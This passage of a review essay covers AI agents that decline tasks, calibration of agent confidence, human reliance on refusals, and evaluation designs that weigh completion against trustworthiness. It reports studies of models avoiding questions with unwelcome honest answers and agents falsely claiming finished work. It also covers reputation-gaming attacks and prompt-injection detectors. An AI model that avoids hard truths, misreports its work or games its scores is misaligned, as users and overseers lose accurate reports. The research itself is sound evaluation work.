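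Fradkin and Krishnan report an actual profit of 30.3 cents per task for Gemini, the highest of the six. The table gives 6.5 cents, and Gemini's estimates separated tasks too poorly to explain the gap. The published figure therefore seems to leave out the $2 penalty, and so to make overconfidence look more profitable than it would be with the penalty included.

Giving the models their own track records improved their forecasts, raising the average stated chance of success from 72.7% to 80.6%, against a true rate of 79.0%. But the models still had to work out which individual tasks they would fail, and their average profit barely changed (8.5 cents before, 8.2 after).

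Each of these auctions had only one bidder, so no model could take work from another. Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models compete for 50 tasks, with a second model trying whenever the first failed. The models solved 29 tasks this way, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone. In a second run, they solved only 23, mainly because Gemini bid aggressively, won more of the work and often failed. When a central program assigned the tasks without bids, the models solved 27. Differences of this size could easily be chance, so the live trial doesn't establish that bidding sends work to the right agent.

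### When nobody acts

In ToolEmu, the run ends when the agent quits, and the user suffers no loss from the delay. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) puts language models in a game where hesitation can be fatal. Four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part. For the other three parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer. In every round it may pass, pay a coin to check one part itself, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

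Caution in this game costs an agent coins and also puts its survival at risk. If all four agents are alive and nobody else volunteers, an agent that passes or checks has at most a 75% chance of surviving. It would do better to volunteer if it is more than 75% sure of the password. With three agents left, the figure is 67%.

Three of the agents ran the same model, and the fourth followed a script and sometimes gave a wrong answer. The table covers the games from runs in which the scripted agent was wrong at least once. The last two columns combine the published survival rates and causes of death.

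| Model | Checks per game | Survived | Died because nobody volunteered | Died after a wrong password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.9 | 84.4% | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 83.6% | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 83.4% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.9 | 74.5% | 19.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 74.0% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 43.8% | 55.6% | 0.6% |

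Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never died from their own mistakes. A rough calculation from the number of volunteers and the causes of death suggests that about 98% of their passwords were right, compared with 91% for GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the higher delivered performance, but more than half of its agents died, so it was the less trustworthy model for a team that depends on someone acting in time.

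Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks a reliable teammate than it would without any memory of earlier games. When the scripted teammate was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 to 1.3 per game, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cut them only from 6.2 to 5.7. The two models that formed little trust were also the smaller ones, and six models are too few to separate the effect of trust from that of general ability. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, so hesitation had little to do with task difficulty.

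An agent may also pass because it wants someone else to go first, since a volunteer risks its life but gets no more than the others if the password is right. The counts of passes and checks don't show whether an agent passed for this reason or because it was unsure of the password.

### Committing to the unknowable

An agent may also attempt a task it has good reason to decline. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions whose answers nobody could know yet, such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. Aggarwal treats declining as the correct choice and counts any answer as a commitment.

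The models committed on 6.5% of the questions when they saw no data, 14.8% when they saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. Over the same range, their stated probabilities changed much less, from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% to 7.7 points.

In a test on 24 market events, models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel of real figures and 37.6% with a full one. The content of the full panel made little difference: when Aggarwal replaced every figure in it with one from another date, the rate was 36.8%. Most of the increase from the short panel to the full one came from three Claude models. Three other models committed nearly every time whatever they saw, and four never did, although one of those four mostly gave output that the scoring program could not read.

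The commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5% if only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count as commitments. Most of the commitments were therefore forecasts such as 55%, which gave a careful client little more information than a refusal would. A client who acted on them would still have done badly, because the forecasts scored slightly worse than a constant 50%.

The models could usually recognise that the questions had no knowable answer. When Aggarwal made them classify a question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time when given the most evidence. They then committed in only 0.4% of those cases.

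Aggarwal also asked matched questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather that a panel did answer, such as whether an indicator stood above 42.6. Each of the 12 models answered at least 98.6% of them, and at least 98.6% of its answers were right. On the unknowable questions about the same subjects, two OpenAI models committed to an answer every time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. These three models would score practically the same on a test with only answerable questions.

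A test with only answerable questions can favour the agent that is worse at knowing when to decline. Aggarwal trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to decline unknowable questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. It got between 88.9% and 98.6% of the answerable questions right, depending on the training run, so it would rank at or below the 12 larger models. With the full panel, it committed to an answer on none of the 40 original market questions, while the larger models did so on an average of 54.0%.

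But this reversal depends on the prompt. When the required format left the small model no room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 46% and 78%, and in some runs it declined many questions it could have answered.

### Avoidance without weakness

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks. Each time, the model had to pick one and start work on it. The researchers define a preference as a stable tendency to choose one kind of task over another, whatever its cause.

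In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Three of the six kinds of job were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among jobs with similar output lengths, the models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones. This gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation was clear among the nine models that always reason before answering (r = 0.83) and less certain among the nine that don't (r = 0.58, p = 0.10).

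Some of these choices could still reflect how poorly the models do certain jobs. The tedious jobs have right answers, so a longer list brings more chances of an error, whereas nobody can mark a metaphor wrong in the same way. The main results compare the models' choices without relating them to how well the models did each job.

The models' choice of questions is harder to attribute to poor ability. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, meaning that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving bad news instead of flattering the user. They caution that the models labelled the questions themselves and disagreed moderately about the labels.

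In a third experiment, the models chose between samples of professional work. They tended to favour scientific and technical jobs and to avoid real estate. The team stopped each response after 300 tokens, so there was no finished work to grade.

These were forced choices, so an agent that picked one task over another hadn't refused anything. But the same tendencies could affect what an agent declines when it is free to do so, and its user would find that hard to detect. Suppose two agents decline to review a business plan. One reviews plans badly, while the other reviews them well but avoids telling people that their plans are poor. Both may say they are not the right agent for the job, and neither produces a review that anyone could check. If the plan is bad, the second agent has withheld the answer the user needed.

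Declining 100 requests that an agent would get right 30% of the time prevents 70 failures and loses 30 successes. Declining 100 tedious requests that it would get right 95% of the time prevents 5 failures and loses 95 successes.

A long record can help tell them apart. Dropping weak tasks raises delivered performance. If an agent's delivered performance instead falls as it declines more, while its skill and the mix of requests stay the same, it must be dropping tasks it handles better than average. A user who has seen a single refusal has no such record. She could insist that the agent attempt the declined work and compare the results, but Wang and colleagues warn that models may put less effort into tasks they tend to avoid, in which case poor results would look like lack of ability.

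### Whether agents avoid the right levels

None of these six studies reports both delivered performance and fulfilled share for the same agents at each task level, though some publish enough data to work out part of this.

| Experiment | Success on work the agent takes on | Success over all requests | Levels of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting in ToolEmu | Not separate from quits | Average scores that give credit for quits | One, all ambiguous |
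| Coding contracts | Follows from acceptance rate and profit | Follows from acceptance rate and profit | Two, solvable and unsolvable, reported together |
| Single-bidder auctions | Only for forced attempts | Upper limit from auctions won | None |
| Escape game | Rough estimate from causes of death | Survival rate | None |
| Unknowable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | Rate of answering each kind | Two, answerable and unknowable |
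| Forced choices | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | Length and type of task |

The coding contracts are the best evidence that agents can avoid the right tasks. Models that made a profit must have accepted solvable contracts more often than unsolvable ones. But these contracts were for tasks that either every model solves or every model fails, which are easier to tell apart than tasks with, say, a 40% and an 80% chance of success. In the auctions, where the tasks were not sorted this way, four of the six models would have forecast better by always guessing their own average. Such models might recognise extreme cases but still misjudge those in between.

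The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether an agent's choices follow its stated beliefs. Barkan and colleagues could predict nearly every decision from the model's stated chance of success. In Aggarwal's study, the rate of commitment rose by 48 points while the stated probabilities moved by about 3. The results differ possibly because Barkan's contract prompt specified the gain and loss and made the model state its chance of success just before deciding. Aggarwal's main prompt gave no payoffs and asked for a probability only as part of an answer.

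Two other results support this explanation. Telling the models to first judge whether a question was knowable cut their commitments with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut them only to 47.6%. In the question tests by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined far more mathematics questions after rating the effort involved, but it didn't single out the ones it would have failed. Making a model assess a task first can therefore make it decline more often without making it better at choosing what to decline.

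## Studies of how people respond to a system that declines

When a system declines, its user has to decide alone or with only part of the advice she expected. She may trust the system less or rely on it less afterwards, and her decision may be better or worse. These effects can conflict, as when trust falls but decisions improve, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

### Admitting doubt

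A system can express doubt about an answer instead of withholding it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. Participants could use any source, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The team took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

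One group saw plain answers. For two others, the team added doubt to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The team chose those answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate whether an answer was right. The system never declined a question.

| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | General doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
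| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Same final answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people became less willing to use it and less likely to agree with it, and their accuracy rose by 9 points. Their belief that the system was trustworthy hardly changed. Doubt expressed in general terms had no significant effect on any of these measures compared with plain answers. The drop in willingness was reasonable, because the system was right no more often than a coin toss and people did best without it.

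The doubt was random, so it probably helped by prompting people to check. Participants who saw first-person doubt said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the system got right and wrong. When it was wrong, people who saw plain answers were correct 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When it was right, people who saw plain answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. Adding first-person doubt to a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while adding it to a right answer lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. The gain outweighs the loss when half the answers are wrong. But if people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, adding doubt at random would lower their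 overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

The wording of a system's doubt can strongly affect how often people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that expressed doubt in the first person. Agreement overstates reliance because it includes people who reached the same answer on their own, and the group without AI did so 58% of the time.

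These results also suggest that a system could improve accuracy by declining some questions. If it had declined the four questions it got wrong, overall accuracy would have been about 77%, higher than in any of the four groups. This estimate assumes that, after a refusal, people would have answered those questions as accurately as the group without AI did.

### Deciding after a refusal

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An image classifier sorted the photographs into those with and without animals and deferred to a person on about 1% of them. The team showed each of 198 people 80 of the deferred photographs, chosen so that the classifier's guess was right half the time.

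Telling people that the classifier had deferred improved their accuracy at labelling images, while showing them its guess reduced it. They labelled 58.4% of the images correctly when they saw neither, 61.9% with only the message, about 56% with only the guess, and about 59% with both (the last two figures are derived from the published averages).

The guess did harm because people followed it when they were unsure, and they tended to be unsure about the images that the classifier got wrong. On those images, seeing only the guess lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 41.9%. On images the classifier got right, the guess raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took.

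If a camera's memory card holds 5,000 images, about 50 are deferred, so an extra 3.5 points of accuracy on those adds only about two correct labels across the whole set. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

A later experiment with 259 doctors and other clinicians found that an AI model's refusals can make some errors more common (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). The clinicians read written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Because each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment, the model could decline to assess one condition while giving predictions for the others.

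Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The team randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the model's predictions or only those the team had not withheld. Clinicians read "the model defers to you" in place of a withheld prediction, and had to confirm beforehand that this message expressed no opinion about the condition. The team used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to imitate an imperfect system.

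The table covers only the predictions the team marked for withholding. Each figure comes from a separate statistical model, so the accuracies do not follow exactly from the error rates.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

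Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a refusal as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the earlier instruction. The conditions with visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily. The researchers note that in this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so counting only correct decisions could make the system look safer than it is.

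The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The main analysis compares each AI group with the cases treated without AI but doesn't test the 5-point difference between the two groups. Participants always treated the cases without AI first, so fatigue could explain part of the rise in missed treatments in both groups.

Familiarity with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The clinicians who had used one were also older and more often physicians, and the team did not test the difference between the two increases for significance.

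Jabbour and colleagues attribute the contrast with the wildlife experiment to partial refusal. The wildlife classifier either gave its answer for a photograph or withheld it, whereas clinicians saw some predictions for a patient and not others. The experiments also differ in their tasks and participants, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, an agent that does part of a job can mislead its user about the part it declines, even when it declines openly.

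Both results complicate the earlier hand-off rule, which treats the other person's chance of success, q, as fixed. For the wildlife images, q rose by 3.5 points when people learned of the refusal, but it appears to have fallen by 7 points for the clinicians.

Neither team measured trust. The closest measure is the clinicians' rating of case difficulty on a scale from 1 to 4, which rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 when the AI withheld its predictions. Two recent papers address people's reactions to refusals more directly. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) is about whether people take a system's advice, and *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) is about how users respond to being refused.

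### When an agent acts without asking

People can also object when an agent fails to hold back. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students each used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages, for five tasks. It never declined a task or asked for approval before acting. After each task, the students rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
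| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. One acknowledged telling it to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. The paper calls this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the task well. High stakes alone don't explain the reaction, since the assignment check had the highest stakes, but students could verify the agent's advice before submitting anything.

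The students' comments suggest that they would have trusted the agent more if it had paused before sending the email. But the experiment didn't test this, because it had no version of the agent that paused. The students also gave the email task the lowest rating for success, so their lower trust may partly reflect the quality of the work. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which could have affected the ratings too.

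With 20 students, the average ratings are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for trust runs from about 2.7 to 3.5 for the email and from 3.6 to 4.3 for the recommendation. The study is large enough to detect that trust was lower for the email than for the recommendation, but too small to estimate the difference precisely. The averages for the other four tasks, between 3.80 and 3.95, are too close to rank, and the difference in trust between the email and the schedule was not statistically significant. The result for approval is much clearer, because students' wish to approve the task first was significantly stronger for the email than for every other task.

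More precise averages would still describe only computer science undergraduates at one university, using one agent with a test email account. The study also measured the students' feelings, but not how much they relied on the agent or how good their decisions were.

### Measuring over-trust and under-trust

Kim and colleagues measured misplaced reliance by people's behavior, treating agreement with a wrong answer as a sign of over-reliance and disagreement with a right one as a sign of under-reliance. This requires questions with known answers and a comparison group without AI, since people also make mistakes on their own. On the questions the system got wrong, 67% of final answers were wrong among people who saw plain answers, compared with 35% among people without AI. The system's answers therefore account for about 32 of those 67 percentage points.

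Another approach is to estimate trust and trustworthiness separately and subtract one from the other. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this during a conversation:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness.

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. A gap above a set threshold counts as over-trust, a gap below minus that threshold counts as under-trust, and anything between is well calibrated. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

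The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the user accepts each response and less on her ratings. The trustworthiness estimate comes from a hidden observer, who labels events in the conversation as good or bad and judges how serious they are. The observer also inserts some of the flaws. The trustworthiness estimate is therefore a researcher's judgement rather than a measured success rate.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps. The system classified 55 steps as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated, but these counts depend heavily on the settings. Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, its language model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. The participants' initial trust, taken from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658 and never exceeded 0.746, so all 15 started in under-trust. If the chatbot had started at 0.65, the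 average participant would have started well calibrated. A threshold of 0.15 would have cut the share of miscalibrated steps from 72% to 49%.

Timing can also create a false gap between the trust and trustworthiness estimates. When the observer inserted a flaw, the trustworthiness estimate fell at once, but the trust estimate could not change until the participant had seen and rated the response. In one session, trustworthiness dropped to 0.49 while trust stayed at 0.88, so the system recorded over-trust of 0.38. One step later, trust had fallen to 0.65.

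The chatbot explained the limits of its answers in only two steps, and participants' estimated trust rose both times. Kim and colleagues instead found lower willingness after first-person doubt, but two cases are too few to establish an effect. Ding and colleagues present their results as a description of the testbed, not of how users behave.

When an agent declines some tasks, the user's belief about its reliability and the agent's record may refer to different sets of tasks, a problem that neither approach deals with. The selective agent in the invented example succeeds at 88% of the tasks it accepts but fulfils only 53% of all requests. A user who thinks she can rely on it 70% of the time under-trusts it by 18 points if her belief is compared with the first figure, but over-trusts it by 17 points if it is compared with the second. A researcher could avoid this ambiguity by asking her,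 for each task level, how likely the agent is to accept a request and how likely it is to succeed if it does.

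## Designs that weigh performance against trustworthiness

Recording whether an agent accepts a task separately from whether it succeeds also helps in testing. If a test scores only caution, an agent can do well by refusing everything. Scoring only finished work favours agents that take risks their users never agreed to.

### Matched controls

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) scored personal assistants on both performance and trustworthiness. The assistants sent emails, shopped and made calls in a simulated world of businesses and people, and a language model played the user. The team works for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, the assistant that did best.

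The trust score is the share of trap runs in which the assistant took no action the user hadn't agreed to. In one trap, a user who hasn't approved a draft says "see what Dana thinks" about it. The assistant fails if it emails Dana. If it asks first, the user tells it not to send the draft. In the matched control, the user answers yes, and the assistant fails if it doesn't send the message. Other traps test whether the assistant will repeat a private detail in a thread that outsiders can read. In their controls, the assistant is asked to share the same detail with someone who needs it.

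An assistant that never acted would score 100% on the traps but fail the controls. The published trust score excludes the controls, so it means little without the control pass rate. Completion is the share of a separate set of 104 errands that the assistant fulfills, with no credit for giving up or passing the errand to a person.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | User replies per control run |
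|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.16 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | not recorded |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.42 |

The first three systems are language models with Fo's tools and a one-sentence instruction. Fo adds detailed instructions, its own working methods and guardrails. The guardrails can hold back a message while the assistant asks the user. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted their agent to pause like this before sending an email.

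Fo scored higher than the plain models on both completion and trust, so the two can rise together. On the trust tasks, Fo met the user's goal without a violation in 85% of runs, compared with 48% to 66% for the plain models. It clearly outperformed Claude Opus 5.5 on trust, though its lead on completion could be chance.

The guardrails prevented about 6 violations per 100 trap runs but blocked about 2 more legitimate actions per 100 control runs. If a violation does as much harm as a blocked action, the guardrails do more good than harm only when more than about 27% of situations are traps. If a violation does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 4%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Olieslagers and colleagues did not measure how often real users meet such traps.

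Fo also interrupts its user more often than the plain models do, even on controls, where she always says yes. The privacy guardrail sometimes removed details she had asked the assistant to share, such as her travel dates. Other safeguards have larger drawbacks. In AgentDojo, an earlier test that the team cites, a detector for hidden instructions cut the attack success rate from 58% to 8%, but it also cut the share of tasks solved when there was no attack from 69% to 41%.

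The team read every violation that the graders flagged and found no clear harms by Fo and 15 to 34 by each plain model. But it has not yet compared the grading model's results with human ratings, and the simulated user made the wrong decision 11% of the time. The team excluded the 32 runs in which such a mistake changed a grade. It plans to release the tasks and graders, which would let people outside the company repeat the test.

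### Counting improper refusals

Qi and colleagues penalise improper refusals in their reliability score, but they count refusing a forbidden request as a success. They also count a partial refusal as a success if the agent offers a safer alternative that meets the user's goal.

In the five-level example, every request is legitimate, so all 200 refusals count as failures and the score equals the share of requests fulfilled. A refusal lowers this score as much as a botched job does, so users who suffer more from botched jobs than from refusals need a further deduction for botched jobs.

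Qi and colleagues compared 13 systems on 100 scenarios, 26 of which tested reliability. Some of these were legitimate requests that looked sensitive. Eight systems passed all 26, and the three worst systems each failed three. The systems were much weaker on safety, where the median system passed 5 of 22 scenarios. In this test, the systems rarely refused legitimate requests, and their main problem was doing things they should have refused.

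Two safeguards, one against instructions hidden in retrieved text and one that blocks risky actions, reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from four to one across 24 scenarios. The agent made no improper refusals with or without them. But only nine of the scenarios tested reliability, and an agent that wrongly refused 28% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the nine.

The combined score can hide improper refusals because it weights each failure by severity from 1 to 5, with reliability failures at 1 or 2 and safety failures at 4 or 5. Suppose a system refuses everything and so fails every scenario that tests reliability or work under tight resources. Its separate reliability score would be zero, but with each weight set to the middle of its range, its risk-weighted failure would be about 0.22, close to that of the second-best system. If it also failed the scenarios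 with hidden instructions, where the user's own request is usually legitimate, its risk-weighted failure would be about 0.46, still better than the figures for the worst three or four systems.

### A trust layer for recorded results

Other designs check whether an agent earned its score. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, run four checks on results that a benchmark has already recorded:

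- They run the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output.
- They trace each answer to a computation or source, to find values that the agent copied or made up.
- They compare the agent's final claim with what the grader found.
- They have the agent repeat the task five times and see whether the results agree.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) by five agents cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) did. Instability was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes came from tasks that the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

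These checks would expose some of the silent avoidance described earlier. The third check can catch an agent's false claim that it finished everything when it skipped the hard part of a job. On Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues confirmed such claims on 17 of 97 tasks for Claude Opus 5 and on 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second check would catch most answers that an agent typed in without doing the work. When the team planted correct answers with no source, the check flagged 36 of 38, but only 2 of 45 when executed code had written the answer.

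The repeat check tests only whether the five new runs agree with one another. One recorded pass cleared all four checks even though the agent failed all five repeats.

None of the checks measures coverage. When an agent openly declines a task, it gets a failing score, the grader confirms the failure, and the agent has made no false claim. The layer therefore treats a refusal much like an honest failed attempt. Its headline figure also divides by recorded passes, so it leaves out declined tasks.

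An agent can look more trustworthy by passing fewer tasks if it is scored on the share of its passes that clear every check. On Terminal-Bench, 16 of Claude Opus 5's 34 passes cleared every check (47%), compared with 17 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 (40%). The ranking reverses when the denominator is all 66 tasks, with Fable 5.1 at 26% and Opus 5 at 24%, though a difference of one task doesn't show which agent is better.

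The repeat check gives the agent another reason to decline hard tasks. Suppose the success rates in the five-level example apply to each run of each task, so the agent has an 80% chance of passing a level 4 task each time it tries. If it passes once, it has a 41% chance of also passing all four repeats. Declining tasks at levels 3 and 5 raises the share of its passes that survive this check from 51% to 64%. The agent loses only about one surviving pass, because it almost never passes a level 3 or 5 task five times in a row.

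### Reputation for each skill

A customer who wants to choose an agent for one level needs a record for that level, but few agents have long records at every level. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study how far an agent's results at related skills can fill the gap. They estimate its success rate at a skill as

(successes at the skill + β × successes at related skills) / (attempts at the skill + β × attempts at related skills).

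The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much results on a related skill count when an agent estimates its success rate. Suppose an agent has succeeded once in two attempts at a skill and 18 times in 20 at a related one. With β = 0.1, its estimate for the first skill is (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2), or 70%. With β = 0, the estimate is 50%, based on only two attempts.

In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing helped most when agents differed strongly, skills were related and records were short. With one attempt per agent and skill, choosing agents by separate records had a success rate 17.6 points lower than always choosing the best agent. Borrowing cut this gap to 10.7 points. It helped little once records were long, and a fixed β did harm when the skills were unrelated.

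Xia and Wang also used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The best single agent succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 54.2%. Xia and Wang appear to have scored both choices on the same runs they used to make them. This favours choosing by app, which can't do worse than the single agent on those runs, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

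Borrowing also lets an agent earn a good reputation for work it has never done. If it has no attempts at the target skill, β cancels out of the formula, and the estimate equals its success rate at the related skills. One success at an easy related skill then gives it an estimate of 100%. In the AppWorld data, an invented attacker with perfect results in a note-taking app and no results in the phone app won the phone tasks from agents that could do them. Limiting how many easy tasks count would not help, because the attack needs only one.

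Selective declining produces the same error without dishonesty. If the formula treats all the levels as related, it gives the selective agent a success rate of 88% at level 3, where its true rate is 40%. A customer would choose the selective agent over the generalist, which actually succeeds 75% of the time. She would then get a refusal or, if the agent accepted, probably a failure.

Xia and Wang found one effective defence, borrowing nothing for an agent that has never attempted the target skill. This removed the attacker's advantage, but they note that an attacker can get past it with a few failed attempts. By their formula, with β = 0.1, one failure at level 3 would lower the selective agent's estimate only from 88% to 85%. If the agent succeeded at its true rate, its estimate would take about 12 attempts at level 3 to fall below the generalist's 75%.

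Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, avoid the problem by keeping a separate reputation card for each type of task, so debugging results never count towards security auditing. Each card also records how strong the checks were, from automatic code analysis, through running tests, to review by experts who try to break the result.

In their example, someone needs a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million in assets. One agent has done 500 debugging jobs with 92% success, plus ten audits that only automated scanners checked. Another has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 audits, and expert reviewers found that 85% of the audits succeeded. The first agent would rank higher on a single overall score, but the second looks better on the cards. The platform could reject the first agent or ask it for a larger deposit, which it would lose if it performed badly.

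Keeping separate cards makes each record shorter. An 85% success rate over thirty audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 68% and 94%. New agents start with empty cards, and Chishti and colleagues leave open how they should get their first jobs. Chishti and colleagues also have no method yet for measuring how strong a check is, and they have not tested the design.

Cards for each task level would show where the selective agent has no record. But they hold only checked results, so an empty card could mean that the agent declined 100 requests or that it received none. Recording refusals on the card would distinguish these cases.

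### Penalties for false claims

If falsely claiming a skill costs nothing, weak agents can copy the claims of strong ones, as in Mittal's lemons model. A platform that wants to penalise false claims often cannot check them and sees only customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. Their simulated sellers are language models that write product listings and may invent features. Each round, a seller's reputation r, between 0 and 1, falls by

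c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ),

or by nothing if the complaint rate is below τ. The platform chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty. The allowance τ covers mistaken complaints about honest sellers. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, because buyers examine their claims less closely and a lie draws fewer complaints.

In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At a 17.5% rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c, and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28c.

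Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the allowance and 91% to 96% under the four other penalty rules that Yang and colleagues tried. Sellers instructed to exploit the allowance mostly exceeded it and lost reputation. The rule fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers invented, but it protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. Sellers became more honest only when they also received a note, after their rating fell, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Together, the penalty and a lasting version of the note cut the share of invented features by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents therefore may not respond to a penalty as economic theory predicts unless something draws their attention to it.

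These sellers lied about products, so any lesson about claims of ability is an inference. Honest agents also fail more often at harder levels, so penalizing complaints can discourage them from accepting hard tasks. Suppose customers complain about every failure and agents are penalized when their complaint rate exceeds 10%. An agent that truthfully claims 80% success at level 4 would have a 20% complaint rate there, so the penalty would give it a reason to decline level 4.

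A fairer allowance would depend on the agent's own claim. An agent that claimed an 80% success rate would be penalized only if it failed more than 20% of the time. One that claimed 60% at level 3 but succeeded 40% of the time would be penalized for the 20 points of extra failures. This penalty would not discourage an agent from openly declining work it could do well, because the agent would have made no false claim.

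### Choosing agents by several estimates

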